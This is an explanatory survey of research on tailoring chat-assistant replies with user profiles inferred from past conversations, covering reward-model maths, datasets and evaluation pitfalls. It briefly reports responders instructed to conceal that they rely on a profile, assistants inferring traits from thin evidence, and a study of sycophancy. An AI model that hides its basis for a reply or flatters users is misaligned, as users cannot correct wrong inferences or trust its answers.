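# Tailoring language-model replies with user profiles inferred from past conversations: methods and tests

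## What an inferred user profile is and how it changes a reply

An inferred user profile is a short, plain-language description of one user of an AI chat assistant. A language model writes it from that person's past conversations or from a record of which replies the person chose. The assistant then reads the profile along with the person's next question, and may answer differently than it would for a stranger. Profiles range from a single line ("prefers short answers") to several paragraphs about the person's work, tastes and beliefs.

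In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe personalisation as a standard feature of AI services with hundreds of millions of users. They write that deployed systems typically personalise replies by putting information about the user into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation starts. It is much less clear whether this helps the user. Automated tests usually show gains, but people who compare the replies often rate the tailored one no better than the generic one.

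### Learning what people like on average

After its first round of training, a language model can continue text but follows instructions unreliably. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good replies for the model to imitate and then ranked several replies to the same prompt. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of two replies to one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like a reply, and then adjusted the chat model until its replies scored well.

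The arithmetic inside the reward model is simple, and it matters for everything later. Write x for the prompt, y1 and y2 for two replies, and r(x, y) for the score. The standard assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 0.8 gives the higher-scoring reply a 69% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the same method earlier, with a reward model that predicts the log odds that a summary is the better one.

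The formula does not include who is choosing. Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer a short reply to a question and 20 prefer a long one. The best-fitting gap in scores is then about 1.4 in favour of the short reply, and a chat model tuned to that score will tend to give short replies to all 100 people. If the split is fifty-fifty, the gap is zero, even though each person has a clear preference.

A less obvious problem is that a preference pair records which reply won but little about how much was at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If, to use invented numbers, 80 richer students each gain 1 point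 from this change and 20 poorer students each lose 10, the group loses 120 points overall, but the comparisons still favour the change 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model trained on data like this ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. Majorities can lose out too, because averaging may dilute a style that a large subgroup strongly prefers, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

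Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" and ask how poorly a chat model that serves this user can serve real ones. They measure this by distortion, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction that training delivers. They show that some distortion is unavoidable when each person supplies only one comparison, and that for RLHF it can grow exponentially with a parameter for how closely people's choices follow their tastes. These results come from constructed worst cases, so they show that the method can produce a poor average result but not that any particular assistant has one.

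Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people rate replies from 21 models. Among the American participants, the most popular model ranked first only 45% of the time when compared with three others chosen at random. That figure reflects both stable differences between people and differences between questions, since the rankings also shifted with the topic. A profile can help only with the stable differences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement within each country over the values they preferred in replies. The English replies of 21 models were so similar that they matched only 41% of the human preference scores. This limits what preference pairs can show about people. For example, if every reply offered to a grieving person is secular,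 their choice cannot reveal that they wanted a religious one.

### The early argument over tailoring

One response is to stop averaging and align the model to each user separately. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) examined this idea in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, soon after ChatGPT gained a memory of past conversations. They called the existing practice the "tyranny of the crowdworker" because it typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people following a developer's guidelines. They compared personalised alignment to a bespoke suit, which fits better than an off-the-shelf one that fits an average build well enough.

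Their list of possible benefits included less effort to get a useful answer and more room for values that the defaults neglect. The risks they listed were profiling without consent, loss of privacy, dependence on the assistant and reinforcement of a user's existing biases. They thought the benefits and risks were hard to separate, since a person may come to rely too much on an assistant that fits them very well. They declined to claim that a model which adapts to a user produces outcomes the user would endorse on reflection, particularly when it works from signals the user never meant to send, which inferred profiles depend on.

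### Three steps from old chats to a new reply

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, divide personalization into three steps. The system infers attributes of the user from past conversations, selects those relevant to the new prompt, and uses them to write a reply. An attribute is a single statement, such as "prefers bullet points" or "is a Java developer", and they require it to be stable, long-term and independent of context. It is relevant if it should influence the reply to the new prompt. The last step succeeds if the reply is better than a generic reply, which is written with no information about the user.

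A small invented case shows the steps at work. Nora has had three chats with an assistant. In one she asked why a spreadsheet formula was failing, got a long answer and wrote back "shorter, please". In another she asked for a week of dinners without meat. In the third she asked for one sentence in French, to tell a hotel that she would arrive late. From these chats a model writes her profile:

> Prefers short answers. Is vegetarian. Is learning French.

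Now Nora asks what she could do on winter evenings. The generic reply goes like this:

> To enjoy a winter evening, you could cook something slow, such as a beef stew, or start a long novel. Board games are good if you have friends nearby, and many towns run evening classes or a choir. If you'd like a project, you could try an instrument or a big jigsaw.

With the profile in view, the same model writes:

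> Since you're learning French, try a French film with subtitles. Or cook a slow vegetable curry.

The second reply is shorter, which Nora may well like, although her only request for brevity was about a spreadsheet. The curry suits her better than the stew if she was planning those dinners for herself and not for a guest. The French film recommendation is based on the mistaken inference that she is learning French, when she only needed one sentence translated for a hotel. Zhang and colleagues use this same inference from a single translation request to illustrate how models infer a lasting trait from thin evidence in real conversations.

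The history H is the three chats, and the profile writer S is a model that turns them into a profile, z = S(H). The responder π is the model that answers. It samples a reply y to prompt x from π(y | x, z) when it has the profile, and from π(y | x) when it gives a generic reply. Many systems have no separate selection step, so they give the responder all of z and rely on it to ignore what is irrelevant.

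The reward model takes the profile as well. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the earlier formula with the profile added, which in the present notation becomes

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x, z) = σ(r(x, y1, z) − r(x, y2, z)).

The preferences of two users with opposite tastes no longer cancel out, because each user has a different z. If Nora's tailored reply scores 1.2 and the generic one 0.4, the predicted chance that she picks the tailored reply is 69%. The accuracy of the scores depends on the profile. If z includes "is learning French", the formula estimates the choice of a vegetarian who is learning French, and Nora may not fit that description. Even if the estimate is correct, the reply she would pick may not be the one that is good for her.

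### Other ways to tell a model who is asking

The most direct alternative to a profile is to give the responder all the old chats, which loses no information. A profile is written from H alone and can't contain any genuine information about Nora that H lacks, so any reason for summarising has to be practical. Long histories take a lot of compute to process at every question, and most of their content is irrelevant. When Nam and colleagues gave a reward model the user's full list of past choices, it did worse than one given trained summaries, especially once the conversation moved to new topics.

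Demographic labels are far shorter. The system prompt might state only a person's age, gender and employment status, leaving the responder to infer the rest. People who share these labels still disagree with each other, and the early essay on personalised alignment lists this kind of categorising as a risk.

The system could also ask users what they want. Participants in the PRISM study described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Such statements require no guesswork about the person, and in *PRISM-X*, the people Kirk and colleagues surveyed viewed methods that ask for preferences more favourably than methods that infer them. But what people say in advance is an imperfect guide. Before chatting, PRISM participants scored the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity, and these scores correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply.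 Kirk and colleagues say the task design may partly explain this.

A profile can also be a learned user embedding, a set of numbers that training adjusts until it helps predict one person's choices. The numbers go into the model where the words of a prompt would otherwise go. They can capture tastes that nobody has put into words, and Kirk and colleagues have since tested them live with returning PRISM participants. In their version, everyone absent from the training data gets the same generic set. Nobody can read an embedding and see what it implies about a person, and it works only with the model that learned it.

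A written profile is better in both respects. If the product shows Nora her profile, she can delete the line about French and keep the rest. The same text can also be used with different models. Nam and colleagues trained small models to write profile summaries, then passed the summaries to GPT-4o, a much stronger model that they did not retrain.

A profile mainly omits the evidence behind its claims. "Is learning French" and "prefers short answers" have the same form, and neither comes with a date, a source or a degree of confidence, so the responder can't tell when a claim rests on a single message. Profile writers can also keep the wrong information. Nam and colleagues warn that an untrained one may focus on what the user talked about and miss how the user likes a conversation to go.

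### Where the data and the verdicts come from

This research often uses two collections of conversations. PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, gathered in November and December 2023. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values and was then asked to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. Up to four models replied to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. Researchers can turn these ratings into preference pairs and link each pair to a particular person.

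That link makes PRISM unusually valuable, but its participants all speak English and are disproportionately White, Western and educated. The histories are short, and the models are now old. The researchers also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so a user like Nora, who dislikes long answers, would have had little to object to.

WildChat consists of real conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's chat models. The first release had one million conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied a larger version that runs to July 2025, and their account raises concerns about building profiles from it. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled form of their internet address. A household may share one address, and one person may appear under several. After removing addresses that looked like shared networks, Hicke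 and Tomlinson had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. That is fewer than one and a half per address on average, which leaves little history for a profile. They also found far too many heavy users and, in the later months, large numbers of automated requests built from identical templates. Zhang and colleagues, who drew their real conversations from WildChat, kept only active English-language users with no signs of automation, which reduced 98,334 apparent users to 16,573.

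We can't tell from either collection whether Nora would prefer the French film to the jigsaw. Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares replies in place of a person. A simulated user is a language model that is given a description of someone and converses, or rates replies, as that person would. When Kirk and colleagues ran their experiment with both real and simulated participants, the simulation got the overall ranking of the models roughly right but was much worse at predicting individual judgements.

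Using a stand-in to judge replies in place of the user is riskier than usual with profiles, because the stand-in may work from the same description as the responder. A judge who reads Nora's profile will see that the tailored reply fits all three lines. A simulated Nora built from those lines would probably like the French film, whether or not the real Nora would.

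## Profiles written by prompting a model

The simplest way to produce a profile is to prompt an ordinary chat model, with no additional training. A developer puts a user's past chats below written instructions, and the model returns a description of the user. The instructions have to cover everything the developer thinks a profile should contain, and researchers have worded them in very different ways.

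### Summaries that grow chat by chat

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which people talked to an assistant about their relationships. For one group, a model read each day's transcript and wrote a summary in two parts. "User Information" contained what the model had learned about the person, and "Interaction Summary" neutrally described the conversation. The researchers wanted the first part to be as specific as possible, for example "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than "likes fondue".

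From the second day on, the prompt also included the previous summary and an instruction to merge it with the new transcript. The merged text replaced the old summary, and the assistant's context included it the next day.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, had set out this kind of update as a formula. With h_i for the i-th chat, z_i for the profile after it and S for the prompted profile writer, it is

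z_i = S(h_i, z_(i−1)), starting from an empty z_0.

The earlier chats do not appear on the right-hand side, so when the model writes Nora's third profile, it has her French request and the second profile but not the spreadsheet chat. If the model drops a detail after the first chat, that detail is lost unless Nora brings it up again. A mistake from the first chat can carry over to the third, where it looks like any other fact.

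Wang and colleagues checked the final summaries of 100 dialogues by hand. About 2.7% of the content was invented, 3.2% mixed up who did what to whom, and 3.9% left out details. In one case, a parent had given in to daughters who wanted a cat, but the summary recorded that the parent gave in to the cat. In another, a person who had named a favourite documentary became someone who "enjoys watching TV". Wang and colleagues considered these rates acceptable, but their dialogues had only five sessions and the model was a version of GPT-3.5, so the rates may differ for a newer model or a year of chats.

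*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same prompt to study flattery. The 38 participants, all students, had each used a chatbot for about two weeks in one continuous conversation. There were no separate sessions to summarise, so the researchers cut each history into chunks of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and ran the update on each chunk in turn. An average history of 34,416 tokens takes seven passes, and the longest takes 24. A cut can fall in the middle of a task, which puts the question in one pass and the outcome in the next.

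The two prompts also differ in what they request. Jain and colleagues asked for "key personality information" in at most 20 sentences. Here is what a model might plausibly write about Nora under each set of instructions (both texts are invented). With the DeepMind wording, the user section after her third chat could be:

> The user was fixing a spreadsheet formula and asked for a shorter explanation. She asked for a week of meatless dinners. She needed one sentence in French to tell a hotel she would arrive late.

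With the wording of Jain and colleagues it could be:

> Is direct and impatient with long explanations. Is a health-conscious vegetarian. Enjoys travel and is learning French.

A chat about a broken spreadsheet formula reveals almost nothing about the user's personality. A model prompted to report personality must either leave that chat out or read too much into it, and "impatient" reads too much into it. The second version omits the hotel, which was the only clue that the French was a one-off. The first version includes the hotel and leaves open whether the meatless dinners were for Nora or for a guest.

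But granular notes also have a drawback. After a hundred chats, Nora's profile would be a list of a hundred errands. The DeepMind prompt has no length limit and no rule for what to drop, so the model would have to choose what to leave out. The responder would also have to infer which errands reveal a lasting taste while answering a question. With a 20-sentence cap, the profile writer does that work once, but the profile loses the details that support its conclusions.

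Neither prompt mentions recording dates, counts or degrees of confidence, and neither forbids guessing. For another group in the same trial, whose profiles came from a questionnaire, Akbulut and colleagues did tell the model not to guess or infer sensitive attributes, to use only what the person provided, and to flag contradictions without speculating. Their prompt for summarising chats has no such instructions, although a chat leaves much more room for guessing than a completed form does.

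### A portrait in one pass

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's demographic details (age, gender, education and so on), their own statements about their values and how an AI should behave, and their conversations with the chosen and rejected replies marked, all in one prompt. GPT-4o then wrote a portrait in paragraphs of up to 150 words. This method works only when the history fits in one prompt, as PRISM's six or so conversations do. Its advantage is that the model can compare evidence from the whole history. For instance, it could find that Nora asked for brevity once in three chats.

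Kirk and colleagues told the model writing the portrait to separate objective facts from inferred conclusions, the precaution missing from the rolling summaries. But they also told it to "infer unstated or hidden preferences", which encourages it to go beyond the evidence.

The paper shows one real participant's data beside the resulting portrait. He is a retired man aged 55 to 64 with a vocational education, and his statement is about people achieving more when they work together. According to the portrait, he values "collaborative principles", wants factual replies with cohesive grammar, dislikes negative language and slang, and tends to reject replies that are too verbose. Some of this may well come from his ratings and comments, but the portrait cites none of them. The verbosity claim looks doubtful because PRISM limits replies to 50 words.

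The prompt includes a sample portrait to show the format. The sample describes a "mature male" who values "collaborative principles", prefers clarity and factuality, and dislikes incoherence and negative language. The retired man's portrait is nearly identical. The researchers may have drafted the sample from his data, or GPT-4o may have copied the sample. One printed example isn't enough to tell which, but copying is a real hazard of prompts with worked examples, because every user's profile can drift towards the person in the example. Comparing many users' portraits with the sample would be an easy check.

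A user would have trouble noticing any of this. Kirk and colleagues instructed the responder not to mention the user description, and Akbulut and colleagues told theirs not to reveal that it had a summary, presumably to avoid stilted replies that keep referring to the profile. These instructions also mean that Nora would get her French film with no hint that it came from a mistake.

### Guessing the reasons behind a choice

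When people have chosen between replies, a model can use those choices to write their profiles, but the choices don't come with reasons. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers the reply "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". That person may want a vegetarian option, like enthusiasm, or prefer short answers.

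Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) address this in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* by testing guesses against the same person's other choices. Their method, SynthesizeMe, has three steps.

1. A model that knows nothing about the user reads a past prompt and its two replies, speculates about what the user might like, and predicts the choice. The program discards the reasoning whenever the prediction is wrong. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts some further choices it has held back.
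2. The model turns the surviving reasons into a persona, which is a profile in the sense used here.
3. With the persona in view, the model goes through the past choices again. After ten more trials, the program keeps the examples that help most on the held-back choices.

The output is a persona and a few examples, each showing an old prompt, its two replies and the one the user chose. An LLM judge reads both and predicts which of two other replies the user preferred.

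The check in step 1 is sensible, but it uses very little data. The program uses the first half of a user's choices for reasoning, the next fifth for checking and the rest for the final test. In one of the two datasets the median user has seven choices, which leaves one or two for checking. If there are two, a worthless set of reasons, whose predictions are no better than coin flips, would still get both right a quarter of the time. If there were ten such sets and their predictions were independent, the chance that at least one got both right would be 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%.

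For the final test, Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They kept users with at least five choices, and used GPT-4o-mini to keep only questions on which reasonable people could disagree. They also dropped pairs on which five strong models all agreed. That left 131 Arena users with 1,338 pairs and 723 PRISM users with 16,705. About half of them, 89 from Arena and 378 from PRISM, served as test users. The last filter removes the easy cases, so a judge with no information about the user does only a little better than chance.

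The table shows how often Llama judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters predicted the user's choice. The margins of error are about 4 percentage points for Arena and 1.2 for PRISM.

| What the judge reads about the user | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Running list of remembered facts | 58.1% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
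| Persona only | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

For the larger, 70B judge, the gain comes from the examples, which are pieces of raw history. Persona text alone does no better than nothing, and adding it to the examples doesn't help. This suggests that showing a capable model a few well-chosen past choices works better than describing the person to it. The running list, which Ryan and colleagues built to imitate ChatGPT's memory, is similar to the rolling summary and adds almost nothing for the 70B judge.

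Personas helped the smaller judge more. Persona text raised its accuracy on Arena by 3.7 points, and by 5.5 points when the instructions for writing the persona came from the 70B model. With those instructions plus examples, it reached 61.6% on Arena and 55.2% on PRISM. Perhaps a weak model needs to have the pattern in a set of choices stated explicitly, while a strong one can infer it. This is only a guess, because the margins of error on Arena are wide.

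The abstract reports a 4.4-point improvement on Arena, which matches the gap between the 70B judge with SynthesizeMe and the same judge with the running list. The gap over the same judge with no user information is 5.3 points. The paper's corresponding figure for PRISM, 3.41 points, is the gain of the examples-only version, which contains no persona.

Ryan and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on other choices from Arena and PRISM, with no information about the individual user. At 70B it reached 71.5% on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, well above every prompted judge. Adding personas changed these scores by less than a point, so learning what users in these datasets generally prefer helped more than a description of the individual. Ryan and colleagues also tried their method on newer judges, and it helped in 12 of 14 cases. The two exceptions were the Gemini 2.5 models on Arena,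 where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68.1% to 66.4%. They suspect that Google had tuned these models on the public Arena data.

Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a persona was a strong match for a PRISM participant's own statement of what they wanted from an AI. Personas from the 70B model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a randomly chosen user's statement 46–47% of the time. The personas therefore contain some information about individual users, but most of the matches the judge accepted would have fitted a stranger nearly as well. When the researchers grouped the Arena personas by theme, 93 fell under "analytical depth" and only 8 under humour.

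Ryan and colleagues used an optimiser to rewrite the instructions for writing personas, keeping the wording whose personas best predicted the choices of a separate group of users. The wording selected for the 8B model includes an instruction to imagine being a detective solving a case of "eerie and surreal events". One of the sample personas in that prompt gives an age, late 20s to early 30s, although the reasoning printed above it concerns only what sort of answers the person likes. Because the optimiser scores wording by how well the personas predict choices, it would not select against an invented age unless the age made the predictions worse.

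### A persona for the losing reply

Balepur and colleagues raise a different objection, that training on preference pairs treats the rejected reply as simply worse even though some people would have preferred it for good reasons. They use abduction, which means reasoning from an outcome to a possible explanation. A model reads a prompt and two replies, describes in one sentence a person who would prefer the first, and then does the same for the second. If Nora's spreadsheet question had drawn a brief reply and a thorough one, the two personas might be "The user is busy and prefers quick fixes" and "The user is curious and prefers full explanations".

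These personas describe hypothetical people. The method works from a single pair and uses no real person's history, so it is mainly used to generate training data for a responder.

Balepur and colleagues had nine models write personas for 300 pairs of replies from each of four datasets: advice questions, Reddit posts, assistant dialogues and memory aids for vocabulary. To score a persona, they showed it to GPT-4o with the original prompt and both replies, and asked which reply such a person would prefer. With personas from Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended reply 91% of the time, and accuracy was only slightly lower for rejected replies than for chosen ones. Three PhD students agreed with GPT-4o's judgments 90% of the time. The students also rated 80 personas and found those for chosen and rejected replies plausible, but judged that the personas for rejected replies were likely to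 fit fewer people.

The 91% is not comparable with SynthesizeMe's 62% because the model wrote each persona after seeing which reply the persona had to justify, and the judge then applied it to the same pair. A persona can pass by describing the difference between the two replies, for example that one is shorter. The researchers forbade exact phrases from the replies, and the students found little copying. Still, the test only shows that the persona coherently explains one choice, and it may not predict the user's next choice.

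In the second half of the work, Balepur and colleagues trained an 8B Llama responder on prompts with personas attached. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It takes the formula for predicted preferences from RLHF and fills in the score as

r(x, y, z) = β ln [π(y | x, z) / π0(y | x, z)],

where π0 is the responder before this stage and β is a constant. Training raises the score of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, which amounts to making the chosen reply relatively more likely for a person described by z. Only the personas for chosen replies went into the final training. Adding the rejected replies with their own personas brought little benefit, probably because rejected replies are worse on average, even for people who would have picked them. The personas for rejected replies became a harder test instead.

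For that test, the persona-trained model wrote new replies, and an LLM judge called Prometheus compared them with replies from a model trained with DPO without personas but given one in its prompt. Averaged over the datasets, the persona-trained model fitted the persona better in 46% of comparisons and worse in 27%. On a combined measure of fit and quality, where 0 means the models are level and 100 means winning every decided comparison, it scored 13 for common personas and 24 for uncommon ones. Apparently, a model that has learned only majority preferences does not easily depart from them when prompted to.

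Tailored replies fit better but answered the question less well. On the assistant dialogues, Balepur and colleagues also compared the persona-trained model with a DPO model that was given no persona. Prometheus rated the tailored reply a better fit in 56% of cases and a worse one in 19%, but a better answer to the question in only 25% and a worse one in 49%. These ratings are uncertain, because Prometheus agreed with two of the researchers about fit only 62% of the time.

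Eight students then wrote 144 personas and rated the replies from 1 to 5. On the advice questions, they found the persona-trained model's replies clearly more personalised and about as good at answering. On the assistant dialogues, the gains were minor. This is better evidence than Prometheus provides, because the people who wrote the personas did the rating. But they wrote each persona for a particular question, so every persona was accurate and relevant. An inferred profile may be inaccurate or irrelevant, and Balepur and colleagues report that their responder also follows irrelevant or harmful personas.

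### What a record of old choices can test

Accuracy is the share of recorded choices, all unseen by the profile writer, in which the reply the user picked gets the higher of the two scores r(x, y1, z) and r(x, y2, z). A rise from 57% to 62%, as on Arena, means five more correct predictions per hundred pairs. If the gain is larger than the margin of error, the profile contains information about that user's choices.

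The figure means little without a baseline, since people share many tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict personal preferences. It reports that models with no profile still beat chance, and explains that what one person wants partly overlaps with what everyone wants. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain.

Even if a profile improves predictions of a user's choices well beyond the right baseline, new replies written from it may not be any better. Suppose Nora has made five more choices, all between answers about spreadsheets and recipes. A judge that reads "Prefers short answers. Is vegetarian. Is learning French." might predict all five. It would do just as well without the last line, so the test can't detect that the line is false. The error has no effect until Nora asks about winter evenings and a responder bases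 a suggestion on it. The same limitation matters when developers use predicted choices as the reward for training a profile writer.

A profile also needs more detail to guide writing a reply than to guide choosing between two. "Prefers short answers" is enough to pick the shorter reply, but a responder can't infer from it how short to go, or whether Nora would still want the full explanation for something as important as her tax return. In Arena and PRISM, both replies in a pair came from models that had no information about the user, so none of the thousands of recorded choices compares a generic reply with a tailored one.

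A profile can also guide the choice among newly generated replies. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses SynthesizeMe this way as a baseline. A model generates 64 candidate texts, and a judge with the user's persona in its prompt runs a knockout tournament to select one. The winner's score depends on how much of its wording overlaps with a reference text, and no user reads any of the candidates.

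## Training the profile writer on recorded choices

A profile writer that is only prompted gets no feedback on which details about a user matter. Training can provide that feedback by testing profiles against the user's recorded choices. The writer produces a profile, a second model uses it to predict which of two replies the user chose, and the writer gets a higher reward when the prediction improves. Nam and colleagues based their method, PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), on this idea.

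### What a fluent summary can leave out

In Pets, the simplest of their datasets, half of the invented users prefer replies about cats and half prefer replies about dogs. An untrained profile writer reads three of a user's past choices and summarizes them in fewer than 50 words. In one case it wrote that the user "prefers short, factual information and tends to reject detailed anecdotes". That may be a fair account of the three choices, but it mentions neither cats nor dogs, and the next choice will be between replies about cats and dogs. After training, the writer described a user as "interested in information about cat behavior and properties", with dogs excluded.

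In this design the reward model reads only the profile, not the history, so if the profile doesn't mention cats, more training of the reward model can't recover that detail. A developer could fix this for Pets by adding "name the favourite animal" to the profile writer's instructions. But with real users, nobody knows in advance which detail will matter, which is the argument for training the writer on recorded choices.

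### One round of training

Each training record contains a user's history H, a prompt x, the reply the user chose (y_c) and the one the user rejected (y_r). The writer S samples a profile z from H, and the reward model scores both replies with z in view. The two models share one loss:

L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y_c, z) − r(x, y_r, z))].

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with a profile added. The reward model can learn from it in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The writer can't, because its output is a string of sampled words and there is no smooth path from the loss back through them. Nam and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The writer finishes a whole profile and then receives a single number,

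R = ln σ(r(x, y_c, z) − r(x, y_r, z)),

which is the loss on that record with the sign reversed. It is always negative, and closer to zero is better.

Suppose Nora, the invented user from earlier, asked about bicycle tyres and chose a short reply over a long one. The profile writer produces two profiles. The first, "Works with spreadsheets, cooks and travels", gives the reward model little information about this choice, so it scores the short reply only 0.2 higher than the long one. The predicted probability of Nora's choice is then 0.55, and the reward is ln 0.55, or −0.60. The second, "Prefers short answers", widens the gap to 1.5, which raises the probability to 0.82 and the reward to −0.20.

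The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares these rewards with the predictions of another network, the critic. If the critic predicted −0.40, the first profile scored 0.20 lower than predicted and the second 0.20 higher, so PPO makes the words of the first less likely and those of the second more likely. PPO also limits the size of each update. If a word had a probability of 0.10, raising it past 0.12 does not improve the training objective any further. A separate penalty for drifting far from the original language model helps keep the profiles readable.

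The next step trains the reward model while the writer is held fixed. The gradient on the gap has size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.45 for the vague profile and 0.18 for the useful one, so the reward model changes most where its prediction was least certain. In the following round, the writer's new profiles go to the updated reward model, so the standard for a good profile shifts during training. Nam and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and chose PPO partly because it works well when rewards shift.

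### How much accuracy improved

Besides Pets, they used two datasets made from UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated replies. In the first, each invented user cares about either helpfulness or honesty. In the second, each cares about some subset of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. They kept only pairs of replies on which the users disagree. They also made a harder version of Pets, in which training covers cats and dogs but the test users like birds or rabbits.

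The table gives the percentage of choices that a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters predicted correctly. The profile writer had 3 billion.

| What the reward model has about the user | Pets | Pets, new animals | UltraFeedback, two types | UltraFeedback, four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 52.7 |
| Nothing, but it models how much users vary | 46.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 56.2 |
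| Learned embedding of 512 numbers | 100 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 55.3 |
| Raw past choices | 100 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.3 |
| Untrained profile | 96.2 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.4 |
| PLUS profile | 99.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| The user's true preference | 100 | 100 | 69.0 | 71.4 |

On the two-type dataset, PLUS scores almost ten percentage points higher than every other method and matches a reward model given the user's true preference. With four attributes, it scores nine points higher than the standard model, about half the gain from supplying the true preference. The abstract's "11–77% improvement" is relative, so a rise from 56.25% to 62.45% with a larger reward model is reported as 11%.

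The new-animals column is the best evidence that the profile writer learned something general. A writer that has learned to look for the user's favourite subject can name rabbits, whereas an embedding trained on cats and dogs is useless for a rabbit lover. But the untrained writer already scored 85.8%, so a language model can do most of this without special training.

Training both the profile writer and the reward model seems to be necessary. When Nam and colleagues trained a writer against a frozen reward model, accuracy stayed between 42% and 54%, presumably because a model that was never trained to score replies can't distinguish good profiles from bad ones. When they trained a 3B reward model on summaries by GPT-4o, a far stronger writer, it reached 59.3% on the two-type data, compared with 69.85% when the writer and reward model were trained together. With four attributes, the gap was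 much smaller, 60.8% against 62.45%.

Most users of a chat assistant receive one reply at a time and never choose between two. Nam and colleagues therefore removed the rejected replies from the histories and presented the rest as ordinary conversations. Accuracy hardly changed, at 68.3% and 62.45%. This is encouraging, but the histories still contained only replies that the user preferred, whereas a real history also includes replies the user disliked, such as the long spreadsheet answer that annoyed Nora. Training still requires recorded choices because the reward depends on them.

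### Real people, new people and other models

PRISM, the collection of rated conversations from real people, is a harder test. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 of its users. In new conversations with those same users, PLUS correctly predicted 62.9% of choices, compared with 59.8% for the standard reward model. For 308 people absent from training, PLUS did worse than the standard model, at 59.7% compared with 62.9%, and the model that allows for variation between users without identifying anyone reached 65.3%.

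With about 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of around 1.5 points, so a three-point gap is weak evidence. Still, PLUS did no better than a model that knew nothing about the new users, and a deployed system must serve new users every day. Giving the reward model the participants' own ratings of what they cared about didn't help with new users either (62.3%). Nam and colleagues think PRISM is too small for the variety of its participants.

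GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without retraining, then used the trained writer's profiles to predict which reply a person had chosen. On controversial topics, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 73% for known users and from 65.9% to 72.1% for new users. GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, scored 74.35% for new users both with and without the profile.

In the most quoted result, GPT-4o wrote new replies to prompts from unseen PRISM users, with and without their profiles, and the tailored reply won 72% of the comparisons. With GPT-4.1 it won 69%. Only a reward model judged these replies. It used each participant's survey ratings and had predicted only 62.3% of new users' choices. A reward model with no information about the user predicted those choices just as well, so the judge may have been rewarding replies that suit nearly everybody. The profiles printed in the paper list preferences for qualities such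 as clear explanations, supporting facts and a range of perspectives. Comparing each tailored reply with one written from another person's profile would show how much of the 72% depends on the individual.

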